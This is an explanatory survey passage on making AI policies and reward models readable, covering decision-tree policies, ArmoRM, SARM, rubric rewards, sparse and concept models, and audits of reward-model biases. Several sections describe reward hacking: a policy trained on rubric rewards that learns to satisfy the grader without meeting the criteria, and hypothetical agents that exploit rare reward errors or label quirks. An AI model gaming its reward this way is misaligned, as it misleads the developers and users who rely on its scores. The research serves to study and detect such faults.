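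Developers can also start with a large tree and cut it down. Ringer and Tokic count how often the agent uses each part of the tree, remove the least-used parts and run the agent again. They undo a cut if the score drops too far. For the spacecraft with variable thrust, the full tree with 1,024 leaves reached 90% of the network's score, a tree with 126 leaves reached 62%, and one with 32 leaves reached 78%. Scores varied so much from landing to landing that the differences between the smaller trees may be due to chance.

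In high-stakes settings, this kind of pruning could remove a leaf that is needed in an emergency. The leaf that makes a jet pull out of a steep dive, for example, might be one of the least used in the tree. If dives are rare enough, none may occur in the test flights, and removing the leaf would not lower the average score. Engineers would need to test each cut in dangerous situations as well, or protect some leaves from pruning.

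### Optimising the tree directly

A decision tree trained to copy a neural network may be too small to represent the network's policy. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, instead search directly for the tree with the highest return. Their method, OMDT, needs a complete model of the task, with every state, every action, and the probability of each result.

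It treats the search as a single optimisation problem. The unknowns include how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the solver tries to maximise

return = sum over states and actions of (how often the agent takes the action there × its average reward)

Each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. The frequencies also have to be consistent, so the agent can't leave a state more often than it starts or arrives there. Further constraints allow only actions that a tree of the chosen size would pick. While it searches, the solver keeps an upper limit on what any such tree could achieve. If the best tree found so far reaches that limit, no tree of that size is better.

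Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 small problems. They allowed each tree at most seven tests and gave each method up to two hours. They scaled the scores so that random actions score 0 and the best possible policy, however complex, scores 1.

| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
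| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT's trees came close to the best possible score on 8 of the 13 problems, and OMDT proved on 7 that it had found the best tree of that size. In a problem where a robot has to cross a three-dimensional grid, a tree with seven tests did as well as a tree with 68 tests that copied the best policy exactly.

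The larger frozen lake shows how imitation can go wrong. The agent has to cross slippery ice, on which it often slides sideways, without falling into a hole. The best unrestricted policy frequently passes through the right-hand side of the lake. Some of the few leaves in VIPER's tree were spent on copying that policy there, although VIPER's own agent never reached that side, and too few remained for the holes on the left. The leaves in OMDT's tree covered the parts of the lake its agent visited.

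These scores also help to separate the points lost by keeping the tree small from those lost by copying. VIPER's tree fell 0.81 short of the best possible score. A tree of the same size can score at least 0.68, so the size limit accounts for at most 0.32 of that gap and VIPER's method for at least 0.49. Someone who had tried only VIPER might have concluded that no readable policy could cross the lake.

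OMDT's main weakness is scale. VIPER did much better even at tic-tac-toe, which has only a few thousand states. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem into smaller ones. Its algorithm calculates how much each state is worth under the current tree, searches for the tree that makes the best next move given those values, and repeats. The paper proves that the algorithm finds the best policy if a tree of the permitted size can represent that policy. But in that case readability doesn't reduce performance, so the guarantee doesn't cover the harder problems where it does.

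SPOT ran on models with up to 7,958 states, with mixed results. After an hour, its policy for the tiger scored 0.84, compared with 0.81 for OMDT's. On a model of a computer-connection protocol, OMDT scored 0.05 and SPOT scored slightly below zero, but SPOT reached 0.64 when it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. The paper reports this as a gain of 1,202%, which is so large mostly because OMDT's score was close to zero. Starting from an OMDT tree in the same way lowered SPOT's score for the tiger to 0.65.

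The tiger's tree shows what these methods offer when they work. Its eight leaves cover all 625 states in the model and amount to a hunting strategy. For instance, if the antelope is near the left wall and the tiger is far away, the tiger first closes the horizontal gap.

The jet has far too many states for either method. Even if each of the 37 numbers that describe its state could only be "high" or "low", there would be about 137 billion states. Engineers would have to use a much coarser model, and the best tree for that model might not be the best one for the jet.

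### Farming and medicine

Nearly all of this evidence comes from games and simulated machines. In a more practical test, Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to copy an expert's rule for fertilising maize in a crop simulator. The resulting program applied exactly the same amounts as the expert's rule, and an agronomist confirmed that the inputs it used made sense. But the expert's rule was only a schedule of three doses, 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. INTERPRETER turned it into five tests, two of which subtract the number of days since planting from an amount of nitrogen. The program is short and accurate, but harder to understand than the schedule it copied.

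Medicine would be a much more demanding test. Kohler and colleagues mention it as a field where people need to understand policies, but they didn't test any medical policies. In treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors repeatedly decide how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give. To produce a policy for these decisions, VIPER would have to run unfinished trees to find out which states they lead to, and no hospital could do that with patients. OMDT would need the probability of every result of every treatment.

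Developers could use hospital records to estimate those probabilities or build a simulator. But doctors give the strongest treatment to the sickest patients, so a helpful drug could look harmful in the records, much as asthma looked protective in the pneumonia model. A tree and a network trained on the same records could agree perfectly and both be wrong. A doctor who read the tree might notice that it withholds a drug from patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The chance of catching such errors is a reason to want a readable policy for sepsis, but a high score in Pong is very weak evidence that a good one exists.

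### What would settle the cost of a readable policy

When a tree scores lower than a network, the cause may be its inputs, its size or the fitting method. A good experiment would measure each effect separately. For the jet, researchers could train one network on all 37 raw numbers and another on the 30 features the aerospace engineers helped choose. They would then fit trees with at most 20 leaves to those 30 features by several methods, and improve the best trees by trying small changes and measuring the return directly.

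Suppose the first network had a return of −400, the second −420, the best tree found −450 and VIPER's tree −520. The features would account for 20 points of the loss and the 20-leaf limit for at most 30, because a better search might find a better tree. The remaining 70 would be due to VIPER rather than to readability.

As in the proposed test of readable reward functions, the researchers would also need to let engineers repair the tree first, then start some flights in rare situations and count dangerous events. If one policy took the jet below the altitude floor in 1.6% of flights and another in 0.8%, the researchers would need about 3,000 simulated flights with each policy to detect the difference reliably.

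If the best 20-leaf tree were still more dangerous than the network, developers could try 50 leaves or 100, but at some size people could no longer follow the whole tree. A tree that large might still be easier to verify than a network, but its users would be relying on the proofs and their assumptions about how the jet flies.

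## Can language-model reward models and agents be built to be readable?

Text has no ready-made measurements like the jet's altitude and distance. A decision tree that tested for particular words would be easy to read but nearly useless, since a helpful answer and a dangerous one can share most of their words. Developers who want a readable reward for text have therefore tried calculating it from scores for named qualities, features found inside the network, and written lists of criteria. A large neural network still has to convert the text into these terms, so people can read only the last part of the calculation. A few researchers have also tried to make the language model itself readable.

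### Scores for named qualities

If an ordinary reward model gives a long answer a high score, nobody can tell whether its length or its content earned it. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced ArmoRM, which scores a response on 19 named objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network reads the prompt and chooses how much each objective should count:

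reward = sum over objectives of (weight for this prompt × score for this response)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose a response scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for safety. If the prompt is a maths question, the weights might be 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a reward of 0.82. If the prompt asks about explosives, the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a reward of 0.58 for the same scores.

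ArmoRM learns its scores from ratings of each quality. Ratings hold more information than comparisons because a comparison records only which response is better, so a pair rated 1 and 5 looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3.

Named scores also made one fault easy to find and repair. Most of the 19 scores tended to rise with verbosity, so the reward would have favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple that removed the correlation across a reference dataset. This correction works only on average, so the reward could still favour length on some kinds of prompt.

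On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model rates the better of two responses higher, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The conventional reward model whose network it reused scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters, more than 40 times as many as ArmoRM, scored 89.3. ArmoRM was also trained on extra data, so its readable form may not be the reason it beat the conventional model, but these results give no sign that the form made it worse.

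A score's name describes what it should measure, but not how the network calculates it. If the helpfulness score rises whenever a response contains bullet points, people will see only that the response scored well for helpfulness. They can also read the weights for one prompt without being able to predict them for the next. Named scores at the end of the network evidently don't make the layers beneath them simpler either. *reward-lens* (2026) measured how far through the network a preference between two responses forms. In a conventional reward model, it consistently formed about 90% of the way through, while in ArmoRM the point varied widely from pair to pair.

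ArmoRM's method also depends on the network already representing each quality, because it fits the 19 scores without changing the network. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models on six tasks, each about a different kind of preference, and found that they often do poorly at capturing several kinds at once.

Later work changes which qualities are scored and how the scores are combined. *Learning What Matters* (2026), which covers images as well as text, uses only the few qualities relevant to each request, so a reader has fewer scores to check. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds response length, signs of refusal, a toxicity score and similarity to the prompt to the network's own representation of the text. Of these, length is the most like a jet's altitude, because anyone can check it. But the reward still depends partly on the network's representation,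 which nobody can read.

### Rewards from internal features

The designers of ArmoRM had to choose in advance which qualities it would score and find ratings for each. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead looked for meaningful units inside the network. Their reward model, SARM, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity in a form people may find easier to interpret.

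Llama 3 8B, the language model behind the largest version of SARM, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 4,096 numbers at every layer. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them. The autoencoder has 65,536 features to describe the same list, but it can use only 192 of them for each token. This limit encourages each feature to stand for one recurring pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

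Zhang and colleagues built SARM as follows:

1. They ran about 50 million passages of ordinary text through the language model and recorded the activity at its middle layer, at the last token of each sentence.
2. They trained the autoencoder to convert each recording into feature strengths, keep the 192 strongest, and rebuild the original numbers from those. Training minimised the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt numbers.
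3. They removed every layer of the language model above the middle one, fixed the part of the autoencoder that calculates the features, and gave each feature a weight.
4. They trained the weights and the remaining layers on comparisons between responses, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

To score a response, SARM takes the features at its last token and calculates

reward = sum over active features of (strength × weight)

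A feature labelled "ethical considerations" has a weight of about +7.1 ten-thousandths, and one labelled "derogatory and offensive" has a weight of about −8.3 ten-thousandths. If a response activates the first at a strength of 2 and the second at 1, together they add about 14.2 − 8.3 = 5.9 ten-thousandths to its reward.

The table shows scores on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark.

| Reward model | Score |
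|---|---|
| SARM (4.3 billion parameters) | 73.6 |
| Skywork, a conventional 8B model | 71.8 |
| SARM, autoencoder trained on every token | 71.5 |
| SARM, random layer in place of the trained autoencoder | 68.4 |
| ArmoRM | 66.5 |

SARM did better than the conventional model overall, though slightly worse on safety (91.3 against 94.2). The fall to 68.4 shows that the pretrained features help and that SARM's score isn't due only to extra parameters. To tell whether the sparse features raised or lowered the score, we would need to compare SARM with the same half-length network with an ordinary output layer.

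Zhang and colleagues also tested how well SARM ranks responses but not how an agent behaves after training on its rewards. In the aircraft experiments, the reward models that predicted preferences best didn't always produce the agents that flew best.

Researchers tested whether people could adjust SARM's preferences by multiplying the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses by a constant. Scores rose for good responses to safety-related prompts and hardly changed for other responses. Part of this result was guaranteed, because changing a feature's weight can't affect responses that don't activate it. The useful finding is that the feature was active mainly where it should have been. A developer could therefore make this kind of correction without retraining, which would be very hard to do with an ordinary reward model.

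However, only the weighted sum is readable, and much of the model's performance depends on the opaque layers below it. In a smaller version of SARM based on a 28-layer model, features from layer 7 gave a score of 36.2 and features from layer 14 gave 62.5. The weighted sum is equally easy to read in both, so the improvement came from the seven additional opaque layers.

The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4o wrote them from examples of text that activated each feature. The examples for "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about tourists in a bar and advice to live frugally under an alias. Those for "ethical considerations" include a stock offer to answer further questions. If that offer reliably activates the feature, an agent could increase its reward by ending every answer with it. A reviewer would have to read the examples as well as the label to notice this.

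*SparseRM* (2025) builds a similar reward model on Gemma 2 9B. Of the ten features most useful for judging truthfulness, four directly concerned whether statements were correct. Another set of features might have led to a different interpretation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and that random autoencoders do as well as trained ones on some tests. In SARM's own comparison, training the autoencoder improved the reward model's rankings, but this doesn't show that the feature labels are correct.

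### Written rubrics

A rubric avoids the labelling problem because people can read the same written criteria that the grader uses. Developers write a list of criteria for each prompt, or have a language model write one, and another language model checks which criteria a response meets. The approach has roots in Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that used the same set of principles for every prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, both from 2025, use a separate list for each prompt.

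*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of all positive weights

Criteria for things to avoid have negative weights, and the score is kept between 0 and 1. Suppose someone asks about chest pain. Telling them to call an ambulance has a weight of 5, while naming possible causes, listing tests, suggesting a follow-up visit and adding a disclaimer each have a weight of 2. A response that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 8 ÷ 13, or 0.62. One that mentions only the ambulance and the possible causes scores 7 ÷ 13, or 0.54. The calculation is easy to follow, but it gives the more dangerous response a higher score.

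Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far a policy exploits readable criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader or a stronger one. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and used three leading models to check whether the responses really met them.

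With the weak grader, all three models rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria at first and 65% by the end. For science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. The policy was increasingly learning to satisfy the grader without meeting the criteria. With the stronger grader, the figures stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't climb. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting one item when the criterion required two, or crediting a claim that the response only implied. Although the criteria were readable, an opaque model decided whether they had been met.

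A stronger grader didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics left things out. After medical training with the stronger grader, judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 less accurate and 2.91 less concise.

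Mahmoud and colleagues read the rubrics and found a possible explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded responses for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. As training went on, the answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

Language models judged overall quality, and each set-up had only one training run, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The results do show that readable criteria don't prevent exploitation, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on an opaque reward model for comparison, so it's unclear whether rubrics are easier or harder to exploit. Readability helped afterwards, because the researchers could count what the rubrics rewarded and see what was missing. With an opaque reward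 model, they would have had to infer this from its scores.

Several 2026 papers propose remedies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers grouping criteria and giving credit only to responses that meet every one in the group. A response that left out the ambulance would lose the credit for everything grouped with it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that rubric rewards first rise and then fall on unfamiliar tasks as training continues. It randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, which reduces the reward for exploiting any one of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes the most direct use of readability by repairing faulty criteria before training starts. That seems the most promising of the three for high-stakes use, since doctors could review the repaired rubric before any agent had learned from the faulty one.

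### Language models that are readable throughout

An agent trained with any of these rewards may still be an ordinary language model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a language model's internal calculations readable. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. Their sparsest models kept about 1 weight in 1,000, so each unit had only a few connections for a person to trace.

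The models learned to continue Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects the opening mark, another records whether it was single or double, and a later part of the model copies that information to the end of the quoted text.

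Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. It averages the number of opening brackets over all the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is much stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible label would be, because they used their explanation to predict a failure they hadn't yet seen.

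Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, so matching a model that cost $1 million to train could cost $100 million or more. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce leading models. Even in these small models, they explained only three circuits by hand. They chose those circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day to explain.

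*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the result from a few circuits to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. This makes the small models more readable but doesn't reduce the compute they need.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the part of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. This method could allow researchers to study a narrow behaviour such as deception with fewer resources, but the ordinary model would still choose the actions, so the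 sparse model would only provide a post-hoc explanation.

Concept bottlenecks require far fewer resources. They force a model to express its internal activity as a combination of concepts before it produces an output. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a related method, which limits a model to a fixed vocabulary of internal codes, had been tested only on fairly small models. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs have since trained Steerling-8B, a concept model with 8 billion parameters.

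Its last stage calculates a score for each possible next token:

score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The model has about 33,000 labelled concepts, from broad topics such as sports to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting. It also learns about three times as many unlabelled concepts, and the remainder covers what neither set captures. In the final version, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to any one token. The contributions add up exactly, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

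After the main stages of training, the concepts accounted for about 88% of the size of these contributions. But that figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of the output people can understand. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder, which would have raised the figure to 100%, but kept it because removing it hurt the model's performance too much. As with SARM, the layers that decide which concepts are active remain opaque, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim people can understand the entire model.

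On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6, about 6 points below the average of six open models of similar size. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6 on a different set of benchmarks, about 12 points below five such models. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing, so these gaps don't measure how much readability lowers scores.

Madsen and colleagues ran a fairer test by training smaller models with and without the concept stage on the same data. They conclude that the concept stage reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale. This is encouraging but still uncertain, because the smallest concept models had an unusual disadvantage. The concept stage makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B, so part of the concept models' improvement with scale came from the shrinking share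 of parameters in that stage.

Concepts should also let people control the model. When the researchers strengthened a chosen concept in an early version, the text expressed it more strongly than when they asked for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2). But the writing quality was lower, at 0.97 compared with 1.59 for prompting, and strengthening had no effect for about a third of the concepts. Further training raised the scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. People can therefore influence the model through its concepts, but so far this makes the writing considerably less fluent.

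### What would show that readability scales

A large concept model can score well on benchmarks while its labels mislead people, so researchers could also test the labels by planting faults. They would alter some of the comparisons to reward, for example, confident medical claims without evidence, then train readable and ordinary reward models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same data. Before any agent trained on the reward, two groups of reviewers who didn't know the faults would look for them. One group would use the readable parts, and the other would use the best available audits of ordinary reward models.

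Suppose the first group found 16 of 20 faults at every model size and the second group found 8. Readability would have helped, and the benefit would have held across a 70-fold increase in size. If the first group's total fell from 16 to 5 as the models grew, the approach wouldn't have scaled, however well the largest model performed. As in the proposed test with pilots, the researchers would also need to correct the faults and have people judge agents trained on the corrected rewards.

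Agents are harder to make readable because their explanations grow with the length of the task. An agent built like Steerling-8B could have up to 160 active concepts per token. If it wrote 10,000 tokens while planning a patient's treatment, the full explanation could contain 1.6 million contributions. Doctors would need a summary, and if another language model wrote it, they would again be relying on an explanation that might not be faithful. Doctors could convincingly show that the agent is readable by using its concepts to predict what it will do for new patients, as Gao and colleagues predicted their model's mistake with long lists.

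## What can be learned by examining an opaque reward model?

Most reward models are still ordinary neural networks, and a developer who already has one may not want to build an interpretable replacement. Researchers have therefore tried to examine these models after training. They measure which inputs affect the score, or feed in artificial cases and check the resulting scores. Some of these audits have found clear faults in reward models that do well on benchmarks. It is much harder to tell which faults will affect an agent, or to show that none remain.

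### A reward for a missing goal

Michaud and colleagues were apparently the first to apply tools for interpreting neural networks directly to learned reward functions. One tool, gradient saliency, calculates how much the reward would change if a single pixel became slightly brighter. In video games, where an object covers many pixels, the researchers instead blurred one region of the image at a time and recorded the change in reward. They used both methods to form hypotheses about what the reward depends on, then tested these with handmade images that might never occur in normal play.

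The simplest case was a game shown in pictures of 11 by 11 pixels. A goal appears in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earns 1 for reaching it and 0 for any other move. To compute the reward, the game's code finds the goal in the picture before the move, then checks whether the agent covers it in the picture after. A neural network learned to predict the reward from an expert's games. It was trained on the true reward for every move, which is much better information than people's preferences.

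The saliency maps showed that the network's output depended almost entirely on the second picture, so it couldn't be following the game's rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut, giving 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if none was. In the expert's games, the goal disappeared only when the agent covered it, so the shortcut always gave the right answer.

Hand-made pictures confirmed the guess. When the researchers removed the goal from the game, the network gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two goals, each in a corner, it gave about 0 when the agent reached one, because the other was still visible. With many goals, the reward was negative.

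The researchers then trained agents in a version of the game with two goals, where the network gave the wrong reward for success. These agents did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network gave about 0 for reaching a goal but slightly less than 0 for other moves, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The network would fail badly in a game with an object that removed every goal, because the agent could earn the reward by touching that object.

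Blurring exposed another shortcut in Seaquest, the submarine game. The reward model depended most on the score display, which changes when the player earns points, so it could predict the reward without detecting enemies. Hiding the display made the model's output very noisy, but it didn't make the learned reward worse relative to the true reward. With the display hidden, an agent trained on the learned reward scored 540, or 58% of the 934 scored by an agent trained on the true reward. With the display visible, the scores were 712 and 1,746, or 41%.

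In Breakout, the saliency maps looked sensible. The reward model depended mainly on the ball, and hiding the score didn't affect its output. But agents trained on it earned less than 40% as much as agents trained on the true reward. The maps were a poor guide to how well either reward model would work for training.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Saliency maps treat every change in a reward model's output as important, but an agent's behaviour depends on how rewards compare with one another. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes can change it completely, even if the two rewards are almost equal.

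Potential shaping is a less obvious way to change rewards without changing which policy is best. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount for each step of delay, a number below 1.

Suppose a corridor leads from A through B to a goal, where the episode ends. The only reward is 1 for entering the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If we give B a potential of 5 and A and the goal potentials of 0, moving from A to B now earns 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, while moving from B to the goal earns 1 + 0 − 5 = −4. Anyone reading these rewards might conclude that the agent should go to B and avoid the goal.

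But the agent gains nothing overall from B's potential. If it steps back to A, it loses 5, and because this loss comes one step later, it counts as 4.5 and cancels the gain. Going straight to the goal gives a return of 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9, the same as under the original reward. In general, the agent loses a state's potential when it leaves that state. Of the potentials, only the starting state's affects the return, and the agent can't control it. Shaping therefore never changes which of two policies has the higher return, although it can make the better one easier or harder to find in training.

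Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, used this fact to simplify reward functions before reading them. Their program searches for the potentials that make the rewards easiest to read, for instance by minimizing their average absolute value. In the corridor, it would select rewards of 0 and 1 over rewards of 4.5 and −4.

The program worked well on simple rewards that the researchers had disguised with shaping. On a 10-by-10 grid, it recovered something close to the originals, even when the potentials were random. But rewards that a model had learned from preferences on such grids still looked very noisy after the program simplified them. On a task where a car must drive out of a valley, the learned rewards became much simpler but kept some noise. Jenner and Gleave think this noise probably reflects real errors, since the program produced clean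 results from simple shaped versions of the true reward. Removing the harmless complexity may help people see the errors, but it doesn't show which ones would affect an agent.

When a language model writes one response to each prompt, shaping is harmless because it adds the same number to the score of every response to that prompt. Doubling the scores, however, can change what the model learns. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that developers usually penalise a language model for drifting too far from the one they started with. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving that penalty, so two reward models that rank every response identically can still train different agents.

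### Why an accurate surrogate can mislead

Another way to simplify a reward model is to fit a surrogate, such as a small decision tree, to its scores. Jenner and Gleave point out that the surrogate usually won't be equivalent to the original. High accuracy on recorded behaviour doesn't solve this problem, because training changes how the agent behaves.

Suppose a reward network for the jet gives between 0 and 1 for almost every step, but mistakenly gives 10 when the jet is upside down, which it is in 1 of every 10,000 recorded steps. A tree that gives 0 for flying upside down but matches the network everywhere else has an average error of 0.001 on the recorded steps. An agent trained on the network could learn to fly upside down all the time. The tree would then be wrong by 10 at every step, and engineers who had read only the tree would have had no warning.

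A reward model can fail in the same way as an imitation of what people want. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Fluri and colleagues showed in 2025 that a small average error in a reward model doesn't generally guarantee a good policy. Training pushes the agent towards whatever earns the highest reward, which may be a rare case where the reward is much too high.

### Scoring every one-word answer

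When answers are very short, researchers can score all of them instead of a sample. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

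The models' scores differed considerably, even between models from the same developer. One developer's Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", while its Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mainly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups.

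To compare the reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs drawn from about 7,500 things, people and ideas. On average, a reward model ordered two items the same way as the visitors about 65% of the time, and two reward models agreed with each other about 78% of the time. ArmoRM, one of the ten, has 19 named scores but still oddly ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* above everything else.

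The item "Black people" came about 200th in the visitors' ranking but about 6,600th in the models' average ranking. The visitors weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, but these differences can't easily explain such a large gap. The researchers suspect that the names of groups appear too often in responses that labellers rejected as unsafe. They couldn't easily confirm this because developers had documented the training data poorly.

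The wording of the question also affected the scores. When the question was about the best thing ever, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal. Labellers normally choose the better of two responses, and Christian and colleagues think this may leave reward models less able to tell bad responses apart. That would be a serious weakness in a model meant to prevent harm, but they didn't test whether asking labellers for the worse response would help.

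An exhaustive search can't go much beyond one-token answers, since a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers. The researchers therefore used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring longer answers. One model's best one-token answer scored about 4.6, but the method found a three-token answer to the same question, "LIFE" with some punctuation, that scored about 9.4. Even a complete list of one-token scores therefore gives little idea of the highest rewards available, and training could push an agent towards the longer answers that earn them.

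### Values inherited from the base model

The difference between "love" and "freedom" appeared in more than one developer's models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question. They used lists of words that experts had sorted into agency, such as "success" and "skills", and communion, such as "friends" and "love". Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

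The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave these words before any reward training. They also paired every Llama 3 model from 1 to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 model from 2 to 27 billion. In all 21 pairs, the Llama model favoured "freedom" over "love" more than the Gemma model did, and the difference tended to grow with model size.

To separate the effect of the base model from that of the data, they trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. They then varied the amount of data from another source between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. More data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to close most of it.

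That figure is not a safe general threshold. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both the Llama and the Gemma ones after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, perhaps because that team's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write.

Many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, and the base model evidently influences which one training finds. Checking every comparison in the dataset would not reveal this influence. A preference for freedom over love is not very dangerous, but a base model could pass on other values that nobody has a word list to test for. Christian and colleagues measured reward scores for single words, so it is unclear how much the differences they found would change the behaviour of an agent trained on full responses.

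### Finding biases in full responses

Auditors can test longer responses by changing one feature at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature, such as redundant phrasing. The preference model disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations. This disagreement may come from the training data of widely used reward models, where these features appeared at different rates in the responses people chose and those they rejected.

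In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in the five strong reward models they tested. Scores also depended on the order of the answers and on the writing styles of particular language models.

These tests can find only the biases that someone thinks to look for. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine candidate biases instead. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or made-up content.

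A plausible explanation of a score may still be wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare two responses and name behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. A second language model then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation was right, adding the behaviour should raise the score and removing it should lower it.

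For one reward model, GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 36% of the time. He and colleagues then trained smaller models on the results of such tests, and the best model's explanations passed 48% of the time. Some failures may be due to clumsy rewriting rather than a wrong explanation. The best model's explanations still correctly predicted which response the reward model preferred in 92% of cases, so predicting the reward model's choices was evidently much easier than explaining them.

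The explanations that passed helped with repairs. He and colleagues examined 50 pairs of responses and identified six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including ones for padding, formal wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They retrained the model on pairs in which the worse response had one of these features. Its score on a test of exploitable faults rose from 70.2 to 78.7. But an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so targeting the biases added only 2.5 points.

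In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to examine reward models. They searched for features whose activity differed most between responses people had chosen for safety and those they had rejected. GPT-4o rated each feature's relevance to safety, and its ratings exactly matched people's for more than 80% of a random sample of 500 features.

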